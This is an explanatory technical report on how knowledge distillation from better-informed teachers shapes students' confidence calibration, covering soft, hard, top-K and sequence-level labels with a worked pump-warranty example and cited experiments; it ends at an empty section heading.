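# Confidence calibration of students distilled from better-informed teachers

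## What does a student learn from a teacher that knows more?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers first used it to get a small, cheap model that performs almost as well as a large one. It is now a routine stage in building language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with recent forms of it.

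A teacher can know more than its student without being larger, often because it has more information. When it produces the outputs that the student will imitate, it has a retrieved document, the result of a tool call, a worked solution or extra time to reason, and the student will later have to answer without these. Students learn skills quite well this way, but appropriate confidence is harder to teach. A teacher that has the solution has good reason to be certain, and a student that copies it may learn to express the same certainty without the information that justified it.

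### The forms of distillation

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. What a student learns depends on how much of the teacher's probability distribution the training data preserve. For example, a teacher asked for Australia's capital might assign probability 0.90 to Canberra, 0.08 to Sydney and 0.02 to Melbourne.

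Hard-label distillation keeps only the teacher's answer. If that answer is "Canberra", training pushes the student's probability for Canberra towards 1, even if the teacher gave Canberra only a slightly higher probability than another answer.

In soft-label distillation, the student learns to reproduce the probability the teacher gives to each possible answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the modern form of the idea in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, where they argued that the probabilities of wrong answers carry much of what a model has learned. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that error is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. In one experiment on handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the student's training set, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probability of "3" that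 the teacher gave to other digits. After the researchers corrected a single parameter, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A student language model learns to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position in a text.

In sequence-level distillation the student trains on complete texts from the teacher. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a student that matched the teacher's probabilities over entire outputs. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so they used one highly probable output per input. Their recipe has three steps: train a teacher, have it write an output for each item in the training set, and train the student on those outputs. For the Australian question the student might train on "Parliament sits in Canberra, so the capital is Canberra. Confidence: 0.95." It learns every token of that, the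 number at the end included. (Usage varies. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, call this "hard" distillation.)

All of these can work from a fixed set of questions and texts. In use, though, a student continues its own writing, which may contain mistakes unlike anything it trained on. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines it as training in which the teacher guides the student on text the student generates. Suppose the student writes "The capital is Sydney". The teacher reads this text and computes, at each position, the probabilities it would have given to the next token. After "The capital is", it gives Canberra a higher probability than Sydney, so training raises the student's probability for Canberra there and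 lowers its probability for Sydney.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are. If q is the teacher's probabilities and p is the student's, forward KL is Σ q log(q/p), an average over the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL is Σ p log(p/q), an average over the student's. The two can differ for the same pair of distributions. For example, if the student puts 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 on the three cities, forward KL is 0.37 and reverse KL is 0.51 (in natural logarithms). Soft-label training minimises forward KL, while on-policy methods have used both.

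In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra text in its prompt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) illustrates this with the question "What is 3 × 4?". As the student, the model answers from the question alone. As the teacher, it is given the question, the solution "12" and an instruction to reason its own way to the answer, and it assigns a probability to each token of the student's attempt. Training then adjusts only the student's probabilities to match the teacher's.

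The method is attractive because it needs fewer and shorter attempts at each problem. Robert and Qader report that in its original mathematics experiments, one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem did as well as reinforcement learning with eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. Each training step takes about twice as much computation, which offsets part of the saving. They count more than two hundred papers that have followed. In every such system, the teacher is better informed than the student but no more able.

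### Privileged information

The teacher's extra material is called privileged information. The term comes from Vapnik and Vashist, who in 2009 introduced "learning using privileged information" for problems in which a learner gets explanations during training that it will lack afterwards. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a learner that must tell from a biopsy image whether tissue is cancerous. During training, each image comes with an oncologist's written report, but at test time the learner has only the image.

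In the distillation method that Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed, a teacher learns to classify from the reports and produces soft labels. A student that sees only the images then learns from both the soft labels and the true diagnoses, with a weight that sets how much each counts. Ordinary distillation is the special case in which teacher and student see the same input. Another approach is to train a model to predict the report from the image and then classify from both, but writing the report is probably harder than the classification itself.

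For language models, privileged information is anything the teacher has when it answers that the student will not have in use. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompts from two self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO. In the SDFT example, a user asks for ten domain registrars with their contact details, and the teacher's prompt contains a complete reference response, including tool calls. In the SDPO example, a user asks for a random picture of an axolotl, and the teacher's prompt contains an earlier attempt that an automatic checker marked as successful. The student gets only the request and the tool documentation.

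### Confidence and calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that a fraction p of the predictions a model makes with confidence p should be correct. Out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 20% of the time and always reports 20%.

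For a language model one must first decide where to read the confidence off, and there are three usual places.

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, one rescales the probabilities of the option letters to sum to 1, so 0.56 on A and 0.08 on each of B, C and D becomes a confidence of 0.70 in A. Answer frequency is how often the model gives an answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten sampled answers are A, confidence in A is 0.7. Stated confidence is the number the model writes, as in "Confidence: 0.85".

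A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely on the same questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question. Stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability, depending on the model. Llama-3.2-3B got 23% of the questions right. Its expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.085 by token probability and 0.625 by stated confidence. A user reading its answers would therefore find it severely overconfident, even though its token probabilities were fairly well calibrated on this test. On easier tests the difference was mostly close to zero or reversed, so it does not seem to be a fixed trait of these models.

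Researchers have not settled on a ranking of the measures either. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared them in 23 model variants and seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by answer frequency, then verbal hedges such as "probably", and finally stated percentages. When a subset of the models answered without being given options, token probability fell behind the hedges, apparently because it then reflects how fluent the wording is. Earlier comparisons also conflict, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best measure can depend on how the comparison is set up, even when the answers stay the same.

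Terranova and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, generally worsened the calibration of token probability and answer frequency but improved the calibration of models' stated confidence. Because a stage of training can affect these measures differently, a claim that distillation makes students overconfident is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) ask that every evaluation state its measure explicitly. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

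### Scoring confidence

Most of the analysis uses four quantities, computed from each answer's confidence and whether the answer is right. To illustrate them, suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9, of which three are right, and five with confidence 0.3, of which two are right.

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 0.60 minus 0.50, or 10 percentage points. A negative gap would mean underconfidence.

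Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the distance between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the bin at 0.9, the model was right 60% of the time, a distance of 0.3. In the bin at 0.3, it was right 40% of the time, a distance of 0.1. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.20. This is larger than the overconfidence gap because overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in the other.

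The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 0.9 confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. The ten answers average 0.29.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. The ten answers form 25 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 of them and ties in 12, so the AUROC is 0.60, where chance is 0.50. Zhang and colleagues use strict pairwise ranking, which gives no credit for ties, and the same answers score 0.36. This version suits a model that gives nearly the same high confidence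 for every answer, since almost all of its pairs are ties.

Describing a model takes several of these numbers. If the model had put 0.5 on all ten answers, its overconfidence gap and ECE would both be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.25, but its confidence could not be used to tell which answers to trust.

### Questions that look alike to the student

In a hypothetical example, a pump manufacturer's help desk receives the same question from many customers: "Is this pump still under warranty?" The answer, A (yes) or B (no), depends on the date of sale, which the customers leave out.

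The teacher looks the date up in a sales database. In 60% of cases it then assigns 98% probability to A and 2% to B, and in the other 40% it assigns 98% to B and 2% to A. The database contains a few errors, but the teacher allows for them correctly, so it is calibrated and the answer it favours is right 98% of the time.

The student trains on this teacher's outputs and then answers new customers' questions without the database. Memorising old sales records does not help, since each new customer has a different date of sale. The student also cannot tell from a question's wording whether the teacher would have answered A or B, so it gives every question in the group the same probabilities.

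How confident the student should be in an answer depends only on the questions and their true answers. The confidence it states also depends on whether it was trained on the teacher's answers, probabilities, or written text, or on the teacher's scores for text the student wrote.

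## Do hard labels and soft labels pass on the teacher's confidence?

A student can be well calibrated even when its better-informed teacher was much more confident, if it sees enough examples and the labels preserve the teacher's uncertainty. The pump example shows how this works and how it can fail.

### Averaging over what the student cannot see

Suppose the help desk trains its student on the teacher's probabilities. Of every ten questions in the group, six have a label of 0.98 for A and four have 0.02. The student has to give all ten the same probability.

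Soft-label training minimises cross-entropy, which differs from forward KL only by an amount the student cannot change. To compute it, one takes the negative logarithm of the student's probability for each answer and averages these using the teacher's probabilities as weights. If the student copied the teacher's usual confidence and put 0.98 on A every time, its average loss would be 1.59, because it would do very badly on the four questions where the teacher favoured B. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the student's probability for A is the average of the teacher's:

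0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.596

This is also the correct probability. Because the teacher is calibrated, 98% of the pumps for which it favours A are under warranty, as are 2% of the others, so 59.6% of the whole group are. A student that answers A with confidence 0.596 will be right 59.6% of the time.

The same argument works in general. Write x for the question, z for the privileged information, t(y | x, z) for the teacher's probability for answer y, and s(y | x) for the student's. Over many examples of one question, the average loss is

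−Σ E[t(y | x, Z) | x] log s(y | x)

where the sum runs over the possible answers and the expectation runs over whatever the teacher might have seen along with x. The student's probabilities do not depend on z, so the loss depends on the teacher only through its average, and it is lowest when s equals that average. If the teacher's probabilities are correct given what it sees, then t(y | x, z) is P(y | x, z), and the law of total expectation gives

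E[P(y | x, Z) | x] = P(y | x)

Averaging an answer's probability over the possible values of z, weighted by how likely each value is, gives the answer's probability when z is unknown. The best student therefore predicts the probability of each answer given the question alone.

Researchers in imitation learning, where a student learns actions from an expert, reached the same result earlier. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that cross-entropy training gives the student the teacher's policy averaged over everything the student cannot observe. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a line and has to reach a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student sees only nearby squares, so it learns to step left or right with probability 0.5 each until an end comes into view.

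That student has the right probabilities for what the teacher would do, but it wanders about. Imitation has a worse result in a second example from Weihs and colleagues, where an agent faces four doors. The first gives 1 point but needs a code, which the agent has to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and opens it. A student that imitates this teacher picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it could have gained 1 point by learning the code.

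The pump student has a similar problem. When a customer leaves out the date of sale, the sensible reply is to ask for it. The teacher never needed to ask, so the student cannot learn to do so from the teacher's outputs. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities for A and B do not make up for this.

### What the missing information costs

Zhang and colleagues prove a related result, their Proposition 1, about confidence that an answer is right. Let μ_T(x, z) be the probability that the answer is right given both the question and the privileged information, and let μ(x) be the probability given the question alone. If the privileged information reveals anything about correctness that the question does not, no function of the question can reproduce μ_T exactly. Under squared error, the best guess at μ_T is its average given the question, which by the law of total expectation is μ(x). The guess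 still has an average squared error of

E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)]

and no amount of training can reduce it.

For answer A in the pump example, this variance is 0.6 × (0.98 − 0.596)² + 0.4 × (0.02 − 0.596)², or 0.221. It is also the difference between the two models' Brier scores, which are 0.241 for the student and 0.020 for the teacher. The student is right far less often than the teacher, and it has no discrimination within the group because it gives every case the same confidence. But its overconfidence gap is zero, which shows that a student can be calibrated even though the missing information necessarily reduces its accuracy and discrimination.

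Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that the mismatch guarantees miscalibrated students, because training makes the student memorise a confidence it has no way to work out. This does not follow from the proposition, since the best guess it identifies is itself calibrated. Something else has to go wrong, such as too few examples or a biased choice of them. (Their own experiments minimise reverse KL, which does not average the teacher in this way.)

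Zhang and colleagues define μ(x) as the student's own success rate, but their proof averages the probability of success given the privileged information. These match only if both refer to the same answer. In the pump example, the teacher's confidence in A averages 0.596, but its confidence in whichever answer it favours is 0.98 on every question. When teachers state their confidence in text, there is a danger that a student could learn the 0.98 perfectly and then attach it to its own guesses.

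### Sampled answers and top answers

Hard-label distillation keeps one answer per question, but it can still pass on the teacher's uncertainty, depending on how the developer picks that answer.

One way to produce a hard label is to sample it from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives A 0.98 on a question, the label is A 98% of the time, and if it gives A 0.02, the label is A 2% of the time. Over the whole group, 59.6% of labels are A, so the student learns to give A 0.596, just as it would from soft labels. A single label doesn't show how confident the teacher was, but the proportion of A's over many similar questions does. Sampled labels are noisier than soft labels, so the student needs more examples.

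The other way is to take the teacher's top answer every time. Then 60% of labels are A and the student learns 0.600, which overstates the truth by only 0.4 percentage points. Suppose instead that the database is less reliable and the teacher, still calibrated, is only 80% sure of its top answer. The true share of pumps under warranty is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The top answer is still A 60% of the time, so the student still learns 0.600 and is overconfident by 4 percentage points.

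If the teacher favours A on a fraction f of the questions, with f above one half, and has confidence c in whichever answer it favours, a student trained on the teacher's top answers overstates its confidence by (2f − 1)(1 − c). The factor 2f − 1 measures how consistently the teacher favours the same answer, and 1 − c is the teacher's doubt, which top answers leave out. Both factors can be large if the teacher has no database. It then gives A a probability of 0.596 on every question, so every label is A, and the student learns to be certain of an answer that is right 59.6% of the time.

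| Teacher | Pumps under warranty | Student's confidence in A from soft or sampled labels | Student's confidence in A from top answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the database, 98% sure | 59.6% | 0.596 | 0.600 |
| Has the database, 80% sure | 56.0% | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| Has no database | 59.6% | 0.596 | 1.000 |

In this example, top-answer labels do the most harm when the teacher knows no more than the student. A better-informed teacher gives different answers to questions that look alike to the student, so the student learns from the conflicting labels to be unsure.

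Experiments on language models confirm this difference between hard and soft labels. The teachers in the experiments described below did not have the kind of privileged information this report considers, so the experiments test the effect of the labels but not of the information gap.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students with 198 million parameters to predict the next token of web text, at first on about 4 billion tokens. The teachers came in seven sizes and were almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.004 and 0.006. Some students learned from the teacher's full distribution over the vocabulary, and others only from its most probable token.

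When measured against the real text, students trained on the teacher's full distribution were well calibrated, while students trained only on its top token were overconfident. The overconfidence shrank as the teacher got larger. One would expect this if larger teachers assign more probability to their top token, because training on that token alone then discards less of the teacher's uncertainty.

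Busbridge and colleagues then scored the same students against the teacher's top token instead of the real text, and the result reversed. The students trained on the top token were now calibrated, and those trained on the full distribution were underconfident. Each student had learned the frequencies of the labels it trained on, but only the full distribution had the same frequencies as real text. Longer training, on 128 billion tokens, brought each student closer to its own labels, so calibration against real text improved for the students trained on the full distribution and worsened for those trained on the top token.

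*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a case between hard and soft labels, in which the student sees only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position. Developers often keep only these because storing the full distributions for a trillion tokens would take about 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. If the teacher gives its top three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over thousands of others, a student trained on only those three numbers learns to ignore the other tokens and scales the three up to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

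Training on only the teacher's top K tokens inflates the student's probabilities for those tokens, even if the developer doesn't rescale the teacher's probabilities to sum to 1. In ordinary soft-label training, the gradient for the student's score on token i is sᵢ − tᵢ, the difference between the student's probability and the teacher's. With only the top K tokens, the gradient becomes T sᵢ − tᵢ, where T is the total probability the teacher gave to those tokens. This gradient is zero when sᵢ is tᵢ/T, which is always larger than tᵢ.

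As an alternative, Anshumann and colleagues draw tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and use their frequencies as the label. At any one position, this label matches the teacher's distribution less closely than the top K tokens would. But its errors go in both directions and cancel out over many positions, while top-K labels always give too much weight to the most likely tokens. The students' ECE was as follows.

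| What the student trained on | 3B teacher, 300M student | 8B teacher, 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 tokens | 0.106 | not reported |
| Top 12 tokens | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Top 50 tokens | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Full distribution | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Training on the top twelve tokens left the larger student just as miscalibrated as the small one, even though it had ten times as many parameters and trained on ten times as much text. With random draws, the small student's ECE was 0.010 even when the label held an average of only 2.4 different tokens per position. This method is close to hard-label training on sampled answers, and it passed on the teacher's uncertainty almost intact.

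Adding real data partly corrects the miscalibration caused by top-K labels. When Anshumann and colleagues gave the leftover probability to the token that actually came next, ECE with the top 50 tokens fell from 0.022 to 0.013. With only the top token, ECE was 0.071 even after this correction.

### Miscalibrated teachers

So far the teacher's probabilities have been correct. If they are wrong, a student trained on soft labels averages the errors too. Suppose the pump teacher puts 0.98 on the answer it favours but is right only 80% of the time, an overconfidence gap of 18 points. The student still learns a probability of 0.596 for A, while the true probability is 0.56, so its gap is only 3.6 points. The student's gap is smaller because the teacher overstates A on some questions and B on others, and these errors partly cancel. If the teacher favoured A every time, the student would have the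 full 18-point gap.

A teacher with a low ECE can still pass on miscalibrated confidence. If a teacher reports 90% confidence on equal numbers of pumps and valves but is right on 80% of the pumps and 100% of the valves, its ECE is zero. The student can tell pumps from valves, and it will learn to be overconfident about pumps and underconfident about valves.

Language models used as teachers are often badly overconfident. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to teach an 86-million-parameter classifier to solve algebra problems with five answer options. The teacher's mean confidence was 74.5%, but its accuracy was 44.7%, a gap of 29.8 points. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities had a mean confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%, a gap of 21.4 points.

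Brown and Russell then replaced the teacher's labels with those of a probe, a small network trained to predict the correct option from the teacher's internal activations. The probe was nearly calibrated, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy. A student trained on the probe's probabilities had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, a gap of only 6.1 points. The two students had the same architecture, questions and training settings, so this is fairly direct evidence that soft labels pass on a teacher's miscalibration. But the probe's labels were also more accurate than the teacher's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. Random guessing scores 20%, so neither student had learned much algebra.

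Another of Brown and Russell's settings, the temperature, matters more when the teacher has privileged information. Like many developers, they trained with a temperature of 2, which softens both models' probabilities by taking the square root of each and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the pump example, this turns the teacher's 0.98 and 0.02 into 0.875 and 0.125. The student learns the average of the softened values, 0.575 for A. After training, the student runs without the softening, which raises its probability for A to 0.647, above the true figure of 0.596. If teacher and student had the same information, the student could match the teacher exactly and the softening would cancel out. With an information gap, it makes the student overconfident by 5 points even though the teacher is calibrated. Busbridge and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1, which avoids this problem, and found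 that it also gave the best students.

A student can end up better calibrated than its teacher. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had the teacher, GPT-5-nano, rate texts for qualities such as politeness and formality and state its confidence in each rating. They turned each reply into a soft label. If the teacher's confidence was 80%, its rating got probability 0.8 and the other possible ratings shared the remaining 0.2. They then trained the student, a much smaller BERT model, on these labels. Over nine tasks, average ECE fell from 0.403 for the teacher to 0.228 for the student, and the Brier score fell from 0.376 to 0.248.

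Averaging would explain this. If the teacher confidently gives quite different ratings to similar texts, the student learns to spread its probability over several ratings. But Wang and colleagues did not train a student on the ratings alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the soft labels. The student was also still far from calibrated, with an ECE of 0.106 on politeness and 0.468 on hate speech.

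The teacher's calibration seems to affect the student's accuracy too. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of small image classifier with 17 different teachers. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. The teachers differed in other ways, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of an effect. But when Kim and colleagues softened the probabilities of overconfident teachers and changed nothing else, the students' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in six teacher-student pairs.

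Their explanation is that an overconfident teacher's label is roughly a mixture of a calibrated distribution and a hard label. The more overconfident the teacher, the closer soft-label distillation comes to training on hard labels, and the less the student can learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to other answers. The argument should also apply to language models, but these experiments measured accuracy on images and provide little direct evidence about how confident a student becomes.

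### Small students, few examples and filtered examples

Even with correct soft labels, the student has to be able to learn the average. A small student may fail to distinguish some kinds of question that its input would let it distinguish. For example, if it cannot tell two kinds of pump apart, it averages over both, so it will be too sure about one and not sure enough about the other, though it need not be overconfident overall.

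The students of Busbridge and colleagues fit this description. They were much smaller than their largest teachers, yet those that learned from the full distribution were still well calibrated against real text. They had most trouble matching the teacher where it was most confident, as one would expect of a model that cannot recognise every context in which the next token is nearly certain. Because of their limited capacity, improving the teacher beyond a certain point made the students worse at predicting text. In a sense, a large teacher is always better informed than a small student, because it gets more out of the same input.

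Having too few examples is a more serious problem. The averaging argument depends on the student seeing the same question many times with different privileged information. Real customers each word their question differently, and a large student can learn that the message mentioning a trade fair has a label of 0.98 for A and the one mentioning a leaking seal has a label of 0.02. If it memorises every label, its loss on the training data falls to 0.10, well below the calibrated student's 0.67. Training therefore pushes the student towards memorising, at least when it repeats the same examples.

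Suppose the student now gives each new customer the answer from the most similar old message, with 0.98 confidence, and so picks A 60% of the time. It will be right 52% of the time, so its overconfidence gap will be 46 points. Soft labels from a teacher without the database would not cause this problem. They would give A 0.596 on every question, so a student that memorised them would still be calibrated. Soft labels normally offer some protection against memorisation, but privileged information can remove most of it by making every label nearly certain.

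How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Busbridge and colleagues trained their students almost entirely on new text, and more of it improved calibration. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a few thousand examples. Brown and Russell made three passes over about 2,000 questions, which may be why even the student trained on their calibrated probe's labels was overconfident by 6 points. The probe may also have contributed, since it labelled the same questions it had trained on and was probably more confident on those than on new ones.

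More data does not help if the developer has filtered it. Many methods keep privileged information only if it led to a successful answer, or build it from a correct solution. Proposition 3 of Zhang and colleagues covers this case. If the information used in training makes the teacher right more often than the student will be, a student that learns the teacher's average success rate as its confidence will be overconfident. The law of total expectation still holds, but the average is now over a biased selection of z.

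Suppose the records of older pumps are hard to read, so half of the lookups that should have led to B fail, and the developer drops those questions from the training data. Of every eight questions that remain, six favour A and two favour B. The teacher is still calibrated on the remaining questions, and nothing in the data looks wrong. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels learns a probability of 0.74 for A, but only 59.6% of new customers' pumps are under warranty.

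## Why does a student that copies whole answers repeat certainty it has no grounds for?

Sequence-level distillation trains the student on the teacher's complete replies, which can state how sure the teacher is. Suppose the pump teacher looks up the date of sale and writes "Yes, it is under warranty. I am 98% sure" or "No, the warranty has run out. I am 98% sure." The teacher is right 98% of the time, so its stated confidence is accurate. A student trained on these replies will also write "98% sure" every time, but it will be right only a little more than half the time.

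### The answer and the figure after it

Training on text applies cross-entropy to one token after another, so the student learns a reply in two parts:

P(answer, figure | question) = P(answer | question) × P(figure | question, answer)

The student gets the first part right. Six in ten of the teacher's replies say yes, so the student gives "yes" a probability of about 0.6. (The exact share of pumps under warranty is 0.596, which the calculations below use.) It gets the second part wrong because the teacher writes "98%" after every yes and every no, so the student also writes "98%" after whichever answer it has just given.

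The student's accuracy depends on how it picks its answer. If it always gives the more likely answer, it says yes every time and is right 59.6% of the time. If it samples from its own probabilities, it is right 51.8% of the time (0.596² + 0.404²).

| How the student picks its answer | Accuracy | Mean token probability | Gap by token probability | Stated confidence | Gap by stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
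| Always the likelier answer | 59.6% | 0.596 | 0 | 0.98 | 38.4 points |
| Samples | 51.8% | 0.518 | 0 | 0.98 | 46.2 points |

So the same model's token probabilities are calibrated, but its stated confidence is far too high. Its answer frequencies match its token probabilities. If a customer asked the same question ten times, the student would say yes about six times and no about four times, and claim to be "98% sure" each time. The Brier score of the stated figures is 0.39 or 0.46, depending on how the student picks its answer. Always writing "50% sure" would improve the score to 0.25.

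Averaging over the privileged information kept the soft-label student calibrated, but it does not rescue the written figure. The teacher only writes "yes" when it is 98% sure of it, so those are the only cases the student averages over. In general, the average figure that the student learns to write after answer a is

E[c(Z) | question, teacher wrote a]

where c is the teacher's stated confidence and Z is the privileged information. If the teacher is calibrated and the student gives each answer as often as the teacher did, the student's mean stated confidence equals the teacher's accuracy. Its overconfidence gap is then the accuracy it lost by not having the database, here 98 minus 51.8.

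The problem remains if the teacher replaces yes or no with the chance that the pump is under warranty. Suppose the teacher writes 98% for six pumps in ten and 2% for the other four. The student learns to write "98%" with probability 0.6 and "2%" with probability 0.4. Many such replies would average 59.6%, the correct figure, but each customer would see only 98% or 2%. Training averages the probabilities of the tokens, which does not teach the student to write a number between the teacher's two.

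There is some evidence that students take their stated confidence from the figures in their training data. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares students trained on different confidence labels. One student was trained on a model's original stated confidence and reproduced it, even where it was far too high. Another was trained on a probe's estimates, and its stated confidence followed those estimates. The pattern also held on questions outside the training domain.

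### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general form of this error, called self-delusion, in which a model that learned from an expert's behaviour takes its own actions as evidence about something only the expert knew.

In the simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand. The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box a 0.5 probability of being opened, and once it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses for itself and picks box 1 at random, it finds "box 1" in its history and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is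 still one half.

The model's mistake is to condition on its action when it should treat the action as an intervention. To condition on an action is to treat it as an observation, which counts as evidence about whatever caused it. An intervention is an action that one sets oneself, without knowing the hidden fact, so it is no evidence about that fact. If θ is the hidden fact and a is the action, the two calculations are

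conditioning: P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ)

intervening: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true, so it belongs in the calculation only when the expert took the action. If the teacher wrote "yes", the probability that a pump is under warranty is 0.98. If the student wrote "yes", the probability stays at 0.596, its value before the student wrote anything. A student that made this distinction would write "60% sure" after a yes and "40% sure" after a no.

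Self-delusion explains only part of this unfounded certainty. If the teacher had put the figure first, as in "I am 98% sure: yes", the student would write "98%" before it had produced an answer that it could wrongly treat as evidence. It would be stating the teacher's success rate as its own.

Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models. The user's words are evidence about the user's situation and the model's own words are not, but an ordinary language model processes both in the same way. They expect the error to be small when the prompt reveals most of the hidden information. For example, a customer who mentions buying the pump last week has effectively given the date of sale, so the student has good reason to be sure.

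Self-delusion can persist even when a model gets feedback. In another of their examples, a model imitates an expert who plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert picks the best arm 60% of the time. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence of which arm was best, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three twenty-round runs. In one of these, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly on the best arm in all three runs.

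Three runs are only an illustration, but *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports results from a similar game over 2,000 rounds, with 100 trials for each setting. In some settings, the learner that conditioned on its own actions picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, so it was right a fifth of the time. The learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Both learners calculated their probabilities exactly, so a lack of training data cannot explain the difference.

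Swamy and colleagues also found that the faulty learner succeeded in more settings when the expert made more mistakes. An error-prone expert's choice is weaker evidence about the best arm, so a learner that wrongly treats its own choice as evidence is misled less. Likewise, a pump teacher with a poor database would write "80% sure", and its student would copy that less extreme figure.

To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the student act during training. After each action, an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what it would have done, and training raises the student's probability of that action. But the student's own action stays in the history, even if it was wrong. They call this counterfactual teaching. The student learns to predict the results of its actions from what really happens, and over many rounds it learns that its own choices are not evidence about the hidden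 fact.

Sequence-level distillation cannot do this, because it uses a fixed set of the teacher's texts. If the student writes "yes" where the teacher wrote "no", the rest of the teacher's reply no longer fits. The developer could switch to a recorded reply that begins with "yes", but that reply is about a pump with a different date of sale. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would remain even if the records contained every possible sequence. More examples help a soft-label student average correctly, but they only make a student that copies whole answers surer that "98%" comes next.

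Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn the same effect into a way to measure what a model does not know. They train it on pairs of independent expert answers to the same question and let it see the first while it predicts the second. A model that knows as much as the experts gains nothing from looking. To test a model, they show it one of its own guesses as though an expert had written it, and see how much its prediction changes. The measure is

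p(y) × [p(y | an expert answered y) − p(y)]

Suppose the teacher samples two answers about each pump. The student gives "yes" a probability of 0.596, which rises to 0.967 after it sees one "yes" from the teacher. The measure is 0.596 × (0.967 − 0.596), or 0.221. This is the same variance as in the previous section, the part of the teacher's confidence that the student cannot work out from the question. The method needs two expert answers to every question and a model that predicts these pairs with calibrated probabilities.

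### Texts that leave out doubt

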